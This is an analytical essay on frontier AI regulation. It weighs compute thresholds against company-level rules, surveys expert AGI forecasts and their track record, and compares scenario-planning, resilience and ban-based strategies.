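A crude filter is acceptable if its mistakes do little harm. Catching a harmless model takes up some of the developer's time with tests and paperwork, but if the filter misses a dangerous model, perhaps nobody will examine it. The threshold should therefore be set low, developers should have an easy way to show that a model is harmless, and regulators should have some means of reaching models below the threshold. The EU's rules roughly do this, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission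 can designate smaller models. The three American states define a frontier model by the compute threshold alone, so Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to them.

Watson would replace the single number with a weighted score for 13 factors, in which training compute counts for 7%. Autonomy and emergent capabilities (abilities that nobody programmed or anticipated) count for 11% each. But an average can hide one serious danger. A model with the maximum score for emergent capabilities and zero for everything else would score 1.1 out of 10. Regulators also cannot measure several of the factors, such as deceptiveness, until the model exists.

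### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI companies rather than particular models. A company's annual spending on AI research and development could determine whether the rules apply to it. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks as a whole and don't approve each loan.

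This approach suits dangers that arise inside a company before it releases anything. By one estimate, only a tenth of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, so a rule about finished models covers only a small part of such a company's work. A spending test is also harder to avoid than a compute threshold. A developer can stop a training run just below 10²⁶ FLOP with almost no loss in quality, but it cannot easily hide a research budget of several billion dollars. American lawmakers have already taken a step in this direction by requiring large developers to report on risks from models they use only internally.

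A law that covers only large companies has a weakness, because a dangerous model may eventually cost very little to build. If algorithms improve threefold a year and computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold, the performance that costs $140 million today will cost about $1.5 million in three years and under $100,000 in five. By then, the law would cover the companies that first built such models but not everyone else who could build one. A compute threshold has the same problem. Both rules mainly give regulators a few years' warning, because a new ability usually appears first at companies that can afford it.

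### What experts expect

How useful compute thresholds remain depends partly on whether larger models alone will lead to AGI. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and it is unclear whether they counted long reasoning and tool use as "current approaches".

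The question also wasn't about when AGI will arrive. Someone could expect scaling to fail and still think that a better method will arrive next year. That would be the worst outcome for a compute threshold, since a new method could greatly increase ability without a larger training run. Scepticism about scaling is therefore a reason to doubt the thresholds, but it doesn't imply that AGI is far away.

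*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues responded, about 15% of those contacted. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers differ by 69 years. The forecasts are too sensitive to wording to justify planning around a particular year.

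The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

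The institute set a high bar by defining AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system at the level of the median human would presumably arrive sooner. The early end of a forecast also matters more to a regulator than the median. The combined forecast in the AI Impacts survey included a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027.

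### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Recent forecasts of results on specific tests have often been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at about 2% and AI experts at about 9%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had reached that standard. Superforecasters made a similar mistake about the Millennium problems in 2026.

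AI researchers' forecasts also changed quickly in the survey by Grace and colleagues. In a similar survey a year earlier, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2060, 13 years later than in the new survey.

Forecasts about jobs have tended to err in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years. Software did become good at many such tasks, but in 2025 American hospitals still had too few radiologists. A radiologist also talks to other doctors and takes responsibility for the diagnosis, and a hospital needs approval and insurance before it can leave those tasks to a machine.

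These few well-known cases are not a full record of forecasts, but they suggest that regulators should not use test scores to predict how soon AI will transform a profession, or treat slow change in a profession as evidence that AI's abilities have stopped growing.

### Preparing for several paths

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, leaves open whether AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate by 2030. In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios it considers plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI systems match or exceed people in most or all cognitive abilities by 2030.

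A government could use such scenarios like this:

1. Work out what could go wrong in each scenario.
2. Adopt the measures that would help in all of them, such as incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
3. Prepare more expensive measures in advance, each with a condition for using it. For example, a government might require tighter security once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.
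4. Keep measuring the things that distinguish the scenarios.

For the last step, Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how far AI research has become automated and how much bottlenecks slow it. They also point out that large changes would come even if progress plateaued. If the cost of running today's models keeps falling, nearly anyone will be able to afford work that only the richest companies can pay for now.

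Preparation can be worthwhile even if acceleration is unlikely. Suppose a €1 billion programme would prevent €50 billion of damage if AI accelerates and would otherwise be useless. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of acceleration is above 2%. An expert who puts that chance at 5% and one who puts it at 40% can therefore both support the programme.

The strategy relies on limits of data, computing or experiments to slow progress enough for governments to notice warning signs and respond. New York's experience suggests that governments may respond too slowly. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the original bill in June 2025, the governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. If the length of task that AI systems can complete reliably doubles every 4.2 months, it grows more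 than 20-fold in the 19 months between the bill's passage and the law taking effect. If progress accelerates further, even a government with an excellent plan could act too late. To avoid this, legislators have to give regulators the necessary powers before the warning signs appear.

Frequent changes also cause problems, because companies need to know which rules will apply when they finish a model. In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) argues that nobody can predict the course of AGI, so rules for it should be flexible and evolve step by step. She bases this on a theory of "wicked" planning problems, in which every attempted solution has consequences that planners cannot undo. But if that is true of AGI, learning from mistakes is also risky, because flexible rules work best for mistakes that governments can still correct.

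### Building resilience while AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to take longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption is slow because companies have to reorganise their work and because mistakes in fields such as medicine are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners first had to redesign buildings and production around them.

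They recommend policies that make society more resilient, or better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. For instance, fixing software flaws faster helps against both human and AI attackers. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because this concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if a model leaks.

This strategy relies on organisations changing slowly. There is good evidence that hospitals and factories do, but criminals don't need a hospital's approval or a redesigned factory, so they can use a new model on the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, for example to find flaws in software before attackers do. This answer is more convincing for software, which a company can sometimes repair within hours, than for a new disease, because a vaccine takes months even in a good case.

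If adoption is fast, this strategy will leave governments with few means of stopping a dangerous system, and they will have to cope with the damage. Most of the money would still be well spent, since better hospitals and safer software are useful in any scenario.

Qureshi recommends similar policies to build resilience, although he expects much faster progress. He argues that attempts to hold AI back are futile because chips and open models will keep improving until an ordinary university laboratory can train human-level AI.

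### Acting before the evidence is in

Others want governments to act before anyone knows whether AI's limits will hold. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Hinton signed it. Doker cites a related warning from the legal scholar Tobias Mahler that once companies have deployed AGI without specific rules, governments will have lost the chance to shape its introduction.

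A ban is needed only if limits of logic, data and physics won't by themselves keep AI at a safe level, but enforcing it depends on another limit, the scarcity of computing. Inspectors can find a site with 100,000 chips and a power station, but not a few dozen chips in an office. If algorithms keep improving, developers will have less computing to hide each year, and governments will have to monitor ever smaller computers or accept that the ban will fail. Qureshi's forecast is a serious objection to a permanent ban, although even a five-year delay could be valuable if governments used it to prepare.

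If AI would have stalled anyway, a ban would do little to prevent superintelligence but could have large side effects. No test can identify in advance which training runs would lead to superintelligence, so inspectors would probably stop some harmless ones, including runs that might have produced models useful for developing new drugs. How many of these side effects a government should accept depends less on when AGI would arrive than on how bad the government thinks the worst outcome would be. Someone who sees a 5% chance of human extinction would accept a delay of several years that would seem absurd to someone who expects AI to affect society about as much as the internet did.
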